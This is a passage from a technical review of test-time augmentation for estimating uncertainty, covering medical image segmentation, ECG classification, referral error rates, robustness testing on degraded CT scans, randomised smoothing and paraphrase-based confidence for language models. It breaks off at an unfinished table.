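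Their networks also received an outline of the vessels, drawn by a semi-automatic tool, instead of the raw scan. If the tool missed a vessel, it was missing from all seven copies too, so the networks could agree perfectly and the uncertainty map would not show the error. Any hospital that runs test-time augmentation only on the last step of a pipeline can miss errors from earlier steps in the same way.

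### Heart rhythms with part of the signal hidden

The same method works on signals other than images, though choosing the alterations takes more thought. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in recordings from an intensive care unit in Kingston, Ontario. They made each altered copy by masking a random 10% of a ten-second recording. They used the average output as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

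Doctors labelled one recording from each of 984 patients for the test. They judged 746 to show a normal rhythm and 123 to show atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter, and declined to classify 87, nearly always because of noise. Another network labelled about 85,000 more recordings for training, and the final model discarded labels that looked wrong.

Masking raised that final model's F1 score only slightly, from 0.63 in a single run to 0.64. The F1 score balances the share of real cases found against the share of alarms that are right. Dropout raised it to 0.66, and using both methods raised it to 0.67. Masking also lowered the ECE from 0.08 to 0.06. For the network that had supplied the training labels, masking made both measures slightly worse.

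The uncertainty differed between clean and noisy recordings, with a p-value below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for all three models. A p-value depends on the number of recordings as well as the size of the difference, so a very small one does not imply a large difference. With 263 noisy recordings among 984, an AUROC of only about 0.62 would be enough to produce a p-value this small, though the actual AUROC may be higher.

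The 87 unreadable recordings are a more relevant test, because a network should refer these cases to a person. The models could not tell them apart from normal rhythms with masking alone, but could when they used dropout, with or without masking. One explanation is that hiding a tenth of a recording barely changes one that noise has already ruined. Masking can also change the right answer, since hiding a continuous second can remove a heartbeat and make a regular rhythm look irregular.

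### When the referred cases are hard for doctors too

Referral prevents an error only if the person who receives the case gets it right. If $c$ is the coverage, $r$ the risk on the accepted cases and $h$ the doctors' error rate on the referred ones, the error rate of the whole system is

$$E = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

Suppose a network is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and the 200 with the largest spread include 60 of those errors. The clinic refers those 200 to doctors and accepts the network's answers for the other 800, 40 of which are wrong. If the doctors are wrong about 5% of the referred patients, they add 10 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 50. If they are wrong about 20%, the total is 80. At 30%, the total is still 100, so referral doesn't reduce errors.

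The doctors' usual error rate is probably too low to use for $h$. *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks* (Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the 2018 work on diabetic retinopathy, found that experienced physicians also had difficulty with the cases that its method marked as uncertain. This suggests that the score picks out photographs that are hard to read, and not only quirks of one network. It also means that doctors make the most mistakes on the referred patients.

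The error rates in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* cover only the accepted pixels, so they leave out $h$. No clinicians took part in the study, and the paper notes that it did not measure how long they would need for the review or whether they would trust the referrals.

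## Robustness and unfamiliar inputs

A hospital that tunes its referral threshold on last year's scans will eventually get a new scanner, or a patient with a disease absent from the training data. Test-time augmentation might help with such changes in three ways. Averaging predictions across augmented copies of an image might make them more accurate on degraded images, though the evidence is mixed. Agreement among the copies' predictions might indicate a network's overall accuracy on new, unlabelled data, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Disagreement might reveal a kind of input that was absent from the training data, but the evidence for this is weak.

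### Averaging over copies of a degraded image

Averaging predictions over altered copies of a degraded image helps when some of the alterations undo part of the damage. If every pixel has independent noise, a mirror image is exactly as noisy as the original, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the other. A light blur reduces this noise by mixing neighbouring pixels. A 3 × 3 Gaussian blur with a width of 0.5 pixels weakens it by about 36%. The same blur does not remove fog, because fog varies slowly across the image.

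This may be why results differ so much between sets of alterations. Molchanov and colleagues' greedy policies lowered the error on corrupted ImageNet, while ordinary crops and flips raised it. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) also concludes that the benefit under an unseen shift depends on the shift, the model, and the number and kind of alterations.

Altered copies can also show in advance which kinds of image degradation a closed commercial product can't handle. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, proposed a test that needs only a few of the hospital's own scans, each outlined by an expert. Software simulates degraded versions of the scans, and the hospital compares the product's output on them with the expert's outlines. The test assesses the product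 rather than an individual patient's scan, since it doesn't average the outputs or measure their spread.

Noise in a CT scan has a spatial structure that comes from how the scanner builds each slice. To simulate it realistically, the software works back from the image to the X-ray measurements, adds the noise a weaker beam would cause, and reconstructs the slice. It imitates a metal implant by placing a steel cylinder in the spine, which produces streaks, and imitates movement by tilting all the slices beyond a certain point.

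Highton and colleagues summarise the damage as a weighted average of the loss in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Deg} = \frac{\sum_s w_s\,(M_{\text{clean}} - M_s)}{\sum_s w_s}$$

Here $M_{\text{clean}}$ is the average score on the original scans, $M_s$ is the average score at severity $s$, and $w_s$ is the weight of that severity. The table gives results for four networks that outlined the liver in 30 test scans.

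| Network | Dice score, original scans | Loss from noise | Loss from metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D U-Net, augmented training | 0.862 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
| 3D U-Net, narrow brightness range | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

Restricting the input to the brightness range around the liver gave the 3D U-Net its best score on the original scans but its largest drops in score on degraded ones. A hospital that tested only its own clean scans would have picked this version over the other two U-Nets and missed the weakness. Highton and colleagues write that augmented training made the 3D U-Net more robust to noise, but its score fell slightly more with that training than without it.

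The noise weights are based on how often each noise level occurs in existing scans. For a second dataset, of lung scans, the mildest added noise gets over 80% of the total weight and the strongest levels get none. This weighting suits a hospital whose scanner will stay as it is, but it fits less well with the team's other aim of anticipating ageing scanners and protocol changes.

### Agreement as a forecast of accuracy

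Expert outlines are expensive, and agreement between copies needs no labels at all. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested whether it can stand in for accuracy. They compared the prediction on a picture with the prediction on one altered copy and computed a score called effective invariance:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if both predictions have the same class}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

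The score is $\sqrt{\hat p \, \hat p_t}$ if the network predicts the same class for the original and the altered copy, and 0 otherwise, where $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are its top probabilities on the two. For example, if a network classifies a photograph as a cat with probability 0.9 and the rotated copy as a cat with probability 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6. If it classifies the copy as a dog, the score is 0. Averaging over a test set gives a score for the network on that set.

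The team ran 150 ImageNet classifiers on the standard validation photographs and on seven shifted sets, which included sketches, artworks and blurred photographs. They altered the images with quarter turns and by removing colour. On the test sets, the correlation between a classifier's effective invariance and its accuracy was above 0.91 for quarter turns and above 0.84 for colour removal.

Effective invariance, which counts confidence as well as agreement, tracked accuracy much better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence on shifted data. The divergence measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, so a smaller value means more agreement. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on the ordinary photographs but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted sets, where the correlation for effective invariance stayed above 0.91. A network that is unsure about everything gives nearly flat probabilities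 to both versions of a picture, so the divergence is small even if the predicted class changes.

The relationship also held for one network across many corrupted versions of ImageNet, with correlations above 0.93. This result is more useful for a hospital, which usually has one network and several sources of data. The hospital could fit a line relating effective invariance to accuracy on its labelled sources, then use it to estimate accuracy on a new source. If labelled sources with effective invariance scores of 0.70 and 0.50 had accuracies of 80% and 60%, an unlabelled source with a score of 0.60 would have an expected accuracy of about 70%.

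Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, tried to forecast the accuracy of 3,222 models on new data. Their score was the share of ten altered copies of an input that received the most common label. For image classifiers, the score explained 89% of the variation in accuracy when the copies were made with strong random distortions, but only 36% when they were made with flips and crops. A method that uses only the model's confidence explained 63%. The forecast errors were closer, at 4.0 percentage points for the score with distortions and 4.4 for the confidence method.

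In ablations on product reviews, one altered copy per input was almost as good as 100. Random errors in the scores of single inputs mostly cancel when averaged over a whole test set. A score meant to flag one patient is not averaged this way, so it needs many more copies.

The forecasts may rank two good networks incorrectly, because the correlation was measured across 150 networks that range from weak to excellent. The rank correlations fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on two very hard test sets, where 83 of the 150 networks had an accuracy below 20%. Deng and colleagues warn that networks with built-in invariance may not follow the pattern. For the averaged network whose spread is always zero, effective invariance under quarter turns is the average confidence.

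Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy when the mix of classes changes. Kalita and Singh trained classifiers on retinal scans of which only 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina) and tested them on a set with equal numbers of each class. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers there were as stable as its other answers. They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by cutting the training images of birds and cats to 2%. The network recognised 9% of these animals, yet on average 82% of the altered copies kept the label of the original.

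Kalita and Singh also estimated accuracy on corrupted images without labels, using a threshold on a score. The estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average when the score was the top probability, and by 12.4 when it was their consistency score. Their consistency score differs from effective invariance, and their alterations were much milder than quarter turns, so the result doesn't directly contradict Deng and colleagues. But it suggests that a hospital should try the top probability first.

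Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such forecasts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence from the tested model alone becomes less reliable as that model's predictions become biased, and adds a second, broadly trained model as a reference. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still considers invariance to small alterations a promising way to predict behaviour on new data. Both positions allow using agreement as a quick first check, then labelling a sample of the new cases.

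### Turning agreement into a confidence

A doctor can't use a forecast for a whole dataset to decide which predictions to trust. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) use agreement to set the confidence of each prediction. They designed their method, SICL ("style invariance as a correctness likelihood"), for test-time adaptation, which changes a network while it is in use, but SICL itself changes no weights.

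Networks that adapt to unfamiliar inputs need a way to measure uncertainty because many adaptation techniques push the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes it more confident whether or not it is right. In one example, adapting to noisy CIFAR-10 images tripled the calibration error.

SICL alters the picture inside the network. The first layer turns a picture into a stack of maps, and Nam and colleagues treat the mean and standard deviation of each map as the picture's style. The pattern left after removing them is its content. The confidence then comes from four steps:

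1. Make 20 variants by adding random noise to the style and keeping the content.
2. Find the share of these variants that keep the original label, $\gamma_{\text{style}}$.
3. Make 20 more variants with the content distorted, and find the share that keep the label, $\gamma_{\text{content}}$.
4. Multiply: confidence = $\gamma_{\text{style}}\,(1-\gamma_{\text{content}})$.

If 18 of the 20 style variants keep the label and 4 of the 20 distorted ones do, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second factor, the fraction of distorted variants whose label changes, lowers the confidence when a network ignores the content. A network that labels every image a ship would keep its label on all 40 variants and get a confidence of 1 × 0 = 0.

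The team tested SICL on severely corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with three kinds of network and five adaptation methods. The corruption stayed the same in some tests and kept changing in others. The table gives SICL's expected calibration error (ECE) in percent, averaged over networks and adaptation methods, alongside the best and worst results from four rival methods.

| Corruption | Dataset | SICL | Best rival | Worst rival |
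|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | CIFAR-10 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Fixed | CIFAR-100 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 22.6 |
| Fixed | ImageNet | 10.7 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Changing | CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 15.4 | 48.1 |
| Changing | CIFAR-100 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 44.4 |
| Changing | ImageNet | 8.4 | 10.9 | 18.6 |

Nam and colleagues report that SICL gives an average reduction of 13 percentage points relative to the mean of the four other methods. Some of those methods did very badly, which inflates the figure. Compared with the best other method in each row, SICL's advantage ranges from 2.5 to 8.3 points and averages about 6. That is still a solid gain, since SICL had the lowest average in every row and uses no labels.

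The main comparison measures only calibration, so it doesn't show whether SICL gives wrong predictions lower confidence than correct ones. Every test image belonged to one of the training classes. Because the method works on the network's first layer, a hospital can't apply it to a closed product.

### Learning from the averaged copies

Test-time prompt tuning shows what can go wrong when a model learns from its own averaged predictions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the numerical form of the phrase for each picture. It makes altered copies of the picture, keeps those with confident predictions, averages their probabilities, and changes the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. CLIP then classifies the original picture with the tuned prompt.

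Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, measured the effect of test-time prompt tuning on ten datasets. Average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.6%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.67% to 11.67%. On satellite images, the ECE rose from 7.4% to 21.5%, while accuracy rose by about one point.

Averaging usually lowers confidence, but tuning the model to reduce the entropy of the averaged prediction can raise it. If the averaged probabilities for two classes are 0.55 and 0.45, the entropy is 0.99 bits, and the easiest way to lower it is to push the leading class's probability towards 1, whether or not that class is correct. Choi and colleagues found that tuning lowered the entropy by 0.50 on average for correct predictions and by 0.44 for wrong ones. On a set of texture photographs, the average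 confidence of the wrong predictions was 0.61.

A second problem is that tuning acts on the average prediction over the copies, while the user gets the prediction on the original. The two labels differed for 20.9% of the pictures, so tuning the average doesn't reliably control the prediction the user gets.

The remedy in Choi and colleagues' paper is to pull the prediction on the original towards the averaged one. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

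$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_{\text{aug}}^{(k)} \log \frac{p_{\text{aug}}^{(k)}}{p^{(k)}}$$

Here $p_{\text{aug}}$ is the average prediction over the augmented copies and $p$ is the prediction on the original. If the predictions on the copies conflict and average 0.5 for each class, an original prediction of 0.9 moves down. Before averaging, the method sharpens confident predictions on the copies and softens uncertain ones. It reduced the ECE to 3.65% with an accuracy of 65.7%, and raised the entropy of wrong predictions by 0.14 on average. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, the average ECE was 5.04% for plain CLIP, 11.99% after ordinary prompt tuning and 3.55% with the new loss.

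### Why the copies can agree on an unfamiliar input

All the methods so far assume that the right answer is among the classes the network was trained on. A classifier trained only on melanoma and nevus will give one of those labels to a photograph of a rash. Either label would be wrong, and rotating the photograph leaves the classifier with the same two choices.

How much the predictions differ across the copies depends on how far the photograph lies from the network's boundary between classes, and an unfamiliar picture can lie far from it. Suppose the network's log-odds for melanoma over nevus are 0.5 for a borderline mole and 6 for the rash, and that altering either picture moves them up or down by at most 1. The probability of melanoma then ranges from 0.38 to 0.82 for the mole and from 0.993 to 0.999 for the rash. From the spread, a doctor would have reason to doubt the prediction for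 the mole, which has a fair chance of being right, but not the one for the rash, which is certainly wrong because a rash belongs to neither class.

Training with augmentation can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect from the spread of predictions across augmented copies, because the network may then ignore the same alterations in unfamiliar images too. Some unfamiliar inputs fall near a decision boundary, and the predictions for their copies will conflict. The spread can therefore catch some unfamiliar inputs, but a small spread is not evidence that an input is familiar.

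### Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Kalita and Singh tested this with 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and ships. The unfamiliar pictures were photographs from CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one run | 0.890 | 0.853 |
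| Share of copies that keep the label | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Label share and change in confidence combined | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Combined score, added noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |

Agreement on the label alone did much worse than the probability from a single run. Noise alone did slightly better than the top probability on house numbers, but Kalita and Singh had not predicted this, so the result needs to be repeated on other data. These results are less favourable than those in *ValUES*, where the spread detected unfamiliar spheres and street scenes very well. The tasks differ, since in segmentation the augmented copies can disagree at thousands of pixels in every image.

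Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results from endoscopy in *TTA-OOD*. They trained networks to recognise three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract, then treated polyps, inflammation and other abnormal findings as unfamiliar. They reasoned that flips and colour changes barely shift the network's internal representation of a familiar picture but push that of an unfamiliar one further away. They applied six existing detection scores to the altered pictures instead of measuring disagreement among copies.

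The gains were small. On a ResNet-18, using both flips raised the AUROC of the best score, ViM, from 0.897 to 0.904. At a threshold that accepts 95% of healthy images, the share of abnormal images that passed as healthy fell from 29.9% to 26.7%. On a vision transformer, three alterations together cut this share from 26.3% to 20.3% but lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.929. Every alteration tested on that network lowered the AUROC of another score, the Mahalanobis distance.

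Pokhrel and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent across all the scores. They compared seven sets of alterations on the same test pictures, so the best results are somewhat optimistic. Even with the best set, a fifth of the abnormal pictures would pass as healthy.

Disagreement between predictions on augmented copies is more useful when something has inflated the network's confidence on familiar kinds of images. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score ranked errors better than the gap between the two largest logits, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. With blurring as the only augmentation, the AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap, probably because a prediction that changes when blurring removes some of the noise depended on that noise. But a detector has to combine such scores with confidence, and when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination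 on other families of corruption, the gain on noise shrank to 0.002.

They also tested adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to the pixels to cause an error. For changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, the consistency score separated attacked from clean pictures with an AUROC of 0.83, while the top probability reached only 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked pictures looked more trustworthy than the clean ones. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by also making the wrong answer stable. Such attacks cut the AUROC to 0.09 with changes of up to 4/255, but only 6% of them still changed the prediction.

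### Randomised smoothing: agreement with a proof

One form of test-time augmentation comes with a guarantee against any attack of limited size. Randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture and returns the majority vote. If $f$ is the network and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed classifier is

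$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, with $p_A$ above one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the majority vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.32.

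The formula comes from the worst case. Among all networks that give class A to 90% of the noisy copies, the one whose majority vote is easiest to change has a flat boundary, with class A on one side and the original picture at a distance of $1.28\sigma$ from it. Moving the picture straight towards the boundary by a distance $r$ lowers the share of A to $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $1.28\sigma$. A shift shorter than $1.28\sigma$ therefore cannot change the majority vote of any other network with the same share of votes.

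The user can run only finitely many copies, so they compute a lower confidence limit for $p_A$. The table assumes $\sigma = 0.25$, a confidence level of 99.9%, and a unanimous vote.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Ordinary test-time augmentation often uses ten copies of an input, and even if the model gives all ten the same label, the certified radius is close to zero. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is large enough to cover the weakest attack above, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 2/255 gives an L2 change of 0.43.

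The radius doesn't cover most everyday changes to larger pictures. Kalita and Singh measured the same kind of distance for mild changes to photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. On one dataset, the average distance was 8.5 for JPEG compression, 18 for a 10% increase in brightness and 39 for a two-degree rotation. All three are far outside a radius of 0.62, though a person would hardly notice the changes.

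The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. The network must also classify noisy pictures well, which usually requires training on them. A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger radius but hides more detail. Most importantly, the certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. If all 1,000 noisy copies of the rash get the label "melanoma", that incorrect label has a radius of 0.62.

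Kalita and Singh offer a certificate for specific mild alterations that takes less computation. They proved that an alteration can change the predicted class only if the gap between the two largest logits is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the alteration moves the logits. If the gap is 3 and the logits move by 2, the label can't change, because $2\sqrt{2}$ is about 2.83. They measured these distances on unlabelled calibration images and used the conformal procedure to set a threshold for the gap, so a new image needs only one run of the model.

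With an allowed failure rate of 5%, the rule certified 23% of the test images, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed label. The network classified 98.9% of the certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others, so the rule also works as a strict filter for reliable predictions. Its guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. It certified fewer than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so it was safe but nearly useless on them.

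## Paraphrased inputs for text and language models

Rotating a photograph does not change its subject, but no operation on sentences is equally safe, because changing one word can reverse the meaning. Test-time augmentation for text usually rewords the question. A user can also shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question or add a clarification that settles an ambiguous word. The shuffling must be undone before the answers are compared, just as a mirrored outline must be flipped back. If "saliva" is option B in one copy and option D in another, the user must compare the words, not the letters.

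### Sentence classifiers

Early attempts edited single words. *STTA* tested such edits on BERT, a 2018 language model that had been fine-tuned to classify sentences on seven benchmarks. One test sentence called a film's story and characters "nowhere near gripping enough". Random deletion removed "nowhere", and BERT's prediction became "very positive".

Averaging predictions over 32 copies of a sentence, made by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words, lowered accuracy by a mean of 0.41 points, and by 2.53 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *STTA* instead sorts the copies by their similarity to the original sentence and by the model's confidence, drops those in the lower half on both measures, and blends the average prediction on the rest with the prediction on the original. This raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.50 points on average,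 but the gains are tiny in absolute terms. The 0.72-point gain on RTE corresponds to two of its 277 labelled sentence pairs, and the 0.20-point gain on a set of 500 questions corresponds to one question.

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) attributed the small gains in earlier work to word-level edits and instead used a large language model to rewrite the whole input. This improved classifiers on text unlike their training data, without requiring access to the classifiers' weights or labels for the new text.

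### Grouping answers by meaning

A large language model answers in free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to compare. If it answers "USA" five times and "The United States" five times, comparing the strings gives an even split and an entropy of 1 bit, although the answers agree. Semantic entropy, introduced by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, groups answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy of the groups' shares. All ten answers here form one group, so the entropy is zero.

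The grouping usually relies on a natural language inference model, a smaller network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, found that a large language model grouped answers better. Another method, which takes less computation, turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the distance between embeddings. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that methods based on inference models generally ranked errors better than methods based on embeddings. Two answers that differ only in a date have nearly the same embedding, even though at most one is right.

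### Two reasons why answers differ

Language models usually draw each word, or piece of a word, at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many users treat agreement between runs, called self-consistency, as a measure of confidence. The sampling temperature, which divides the logits before each draw, controls the randomness. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word, so repeating the question adds little, but rewording it may still change the answer.

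A user can separate the two sources by asking several paraphrases of a question and collecting several answers to each, for example four answers to each of three wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates paraphrasing with a question about Arthur Balfour's successor, Henry Campbell-Bannerman.

| Wording | Campbell-Bannerman | Asquith | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
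| Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour? | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain? | 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After Arthur Balfour, who became the British Prime Minister? | 1 | 3 | 0.81 |
| All twelve answers | 8 | 4 | 0.92 |

Sampling accounts for 0.54 bits, the average entropy within a wording. The remaining 0.38 bits are the mutual information between wording and answer, the same measure used for augmented images. A user who asked only the first question would see perfect agreement, even though the answer to the third is wrong three times out of four.

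Some of the 0.38 bits may be due to chance, since four answers per wording will rarely split in the same proportions even if the wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues, who measure variance between embeddings instead of entropy, allow for this by estimating a baseline. If wording had no effect, differences between wordings would still make up about $1/n_s$ of the total variance, where $n_s$ is the number of answers per wording. In the example, counting Asquith as 0 and Campbell-Bannerman as 1, differences between wordings make up 44% of the variance, compared with a baseline of 25%. For the chat version of Llama 2, also with three wordings and four answers per wording, the share on trivia questions was 41%.

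With only one answer per wording, the effect of the wording can't be separated from the randomness of sampling. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each altered question once, so it treats its estimate of the wording's effect as an upper bound. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds a third source of uncertainty, gaps in knowledge, which it estimates from an ensemble of models. It warns that the three don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous question also makes the sampled answers vary more.

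### Questions that are themselves ambiguous

The question "Who is the president of this country?" has no single answer unless the country is specified. Hou and colleagues have a language model write several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and add each one to the question. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits as it did for the three wordings. A model that knows every president gives one steady answer per clarification, so all the entropy is mutual information between clarification and answer. The right name for this part depends on whether the rewritten inputs resolve an ambiguity in the question or preserve its meaning. Hou and colleagues call it aleatoric, because more training would not reveal which country the user meant. Cox and colleagues call the corresponding term in their own split epistemic, because their paraphrases all ask the same question and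 a better model would ignore the wording.

Hou and colleagues tested the mutual information on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a benchmark that marks which questions are ambiguous. With GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, it detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717. Semantic entropy scored 0.549, and asking GPT-3.5 directly to rate each question's ambiguity gave 0.550. With the benchmark's human-written clarifications, the AUROC was 0.898, so the weak step is generating the right clarifications. A system could also show the clarifications to the user and ask which one applies.

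### Confidence from rewordings in older models

The first methods to turn rewordings into a confidence score date from the period of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, request $k$ paraphrases in one call, have the model answer each, and compare these answers with $y_0$, the answer to the original question:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

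Here $s$ measures the similarity of two answers, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity of paraphrase $i$ to the original question, so a poor paraphrase counts for less. In one example, GPT-3 assigned 92% probability to the wrong answer "No" when asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Two of four paraphrases produced the answer "Yes", and the confidence fell to 0.50.

Across five models and four question-answering benchmarks, SPUQ cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half compared with earlier methods, and the benefit levelled off at around five altered copies. Rewording does not explain all of this improvement, because the method could also raise the sampling temperature, and Gao and colleagues found that a higher temperature lowered the ECE too.

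*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) used a simpler rule. The model answers ten rewordings of a multiple-choice question with the randomness switched off. The most common answer is the prediction, and its share of the ten is the confidence. Of four styles of rewording, replacing words with synonyms and making the question longer worked best. The table shows results for the longer rewordings on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A single answer always counts as 100% confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

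| Model | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Single answer | 74.2% | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| Mistral-7B | Repeated sampling | 74.6% | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B | Longer rewordings | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-13B | Single answer | 50.8% | 0.500 | 0.983 |
| Llama-2-13B | Repeated sampling | 46.2% | 0.753 | 0.679 |
| Llama-2-13B | Longer rewordings | 44.1% | 0.784 | 0.715 |

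Rewording made Mistral's errors much easier to spot, but it also added many errors, so the Brier score is a fairer measure than the AUROC. Rewording and repeated sampling have nearly the same Brier score for Mistral, while repeated sampling has the better score for Llama. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that well-tuned rewording without random sampling matches or beats the alternatives on every measure. A user can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to estimate confidence, as SPUQ does.

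Yang and colleagues also explain why the share of matching answers can behave like a probability. Suppose each rewording shifts the network's final representation at random, and the shift towards the second-best answer follows a logistic distribution. The share of rewordings that keep the top answer then equals the model's own softmax probability. If the log-odds of the top answer are 1.4, for example, both are 0.80. Rewording would thus recover a probability that providers of closed models often withhold, though that probability may itself be badly calibrated.

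Cox and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they kept the number of answers fixed. Among chat models of that period, spreading the answers across several wordings predicted errors better than drawing them all from one. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.835 with twelve answers to one wording and 0.874 with three answers to each of four wordings. The chat version of Llama 2 also improved, from 0.792 with one wording to 0.836 with six. The base version, which had no further training for conversation, hardly changed (0.875 to 0.881).

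### How much wording matters to newer models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family from 2025, on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. Random sampling was switched off, so almost any change in the answers came from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but many individual answers changed in ways that cancelled out in the average. For example, the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both on the original wordings and by majority vote over each question's wordings. The original answer and the majority answer still received different grades (correct, wrong or no attempt) on 23% of the questions.

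On 48% of school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen 3 model answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4.1 was inconsistent in this way on 30%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model knows the answer but fails to retrieve it reliably. Some of those correct answers must be luck, since a model guessing between two candidates will usually pick the right one for at least one wording. In a follow-up, they asked models to write paraphrases before answering. GPT-3.5's correct answers on SimpleQA rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to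 answer far less often. This makes it harder for a user to know when to trust the model.

### Does agreement predict correctness?

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four scores on 16 models and six benchmarks. Three were the model's stated confidence, agreement over repeated samples, and agreement over paraphrases. The fourth, their own method C3, adds a harmless sentence before the question without changing the question's wording. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year. They collect 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them, and the score is high when the two sets of answers are similar. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the models.

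| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | Added sentence |
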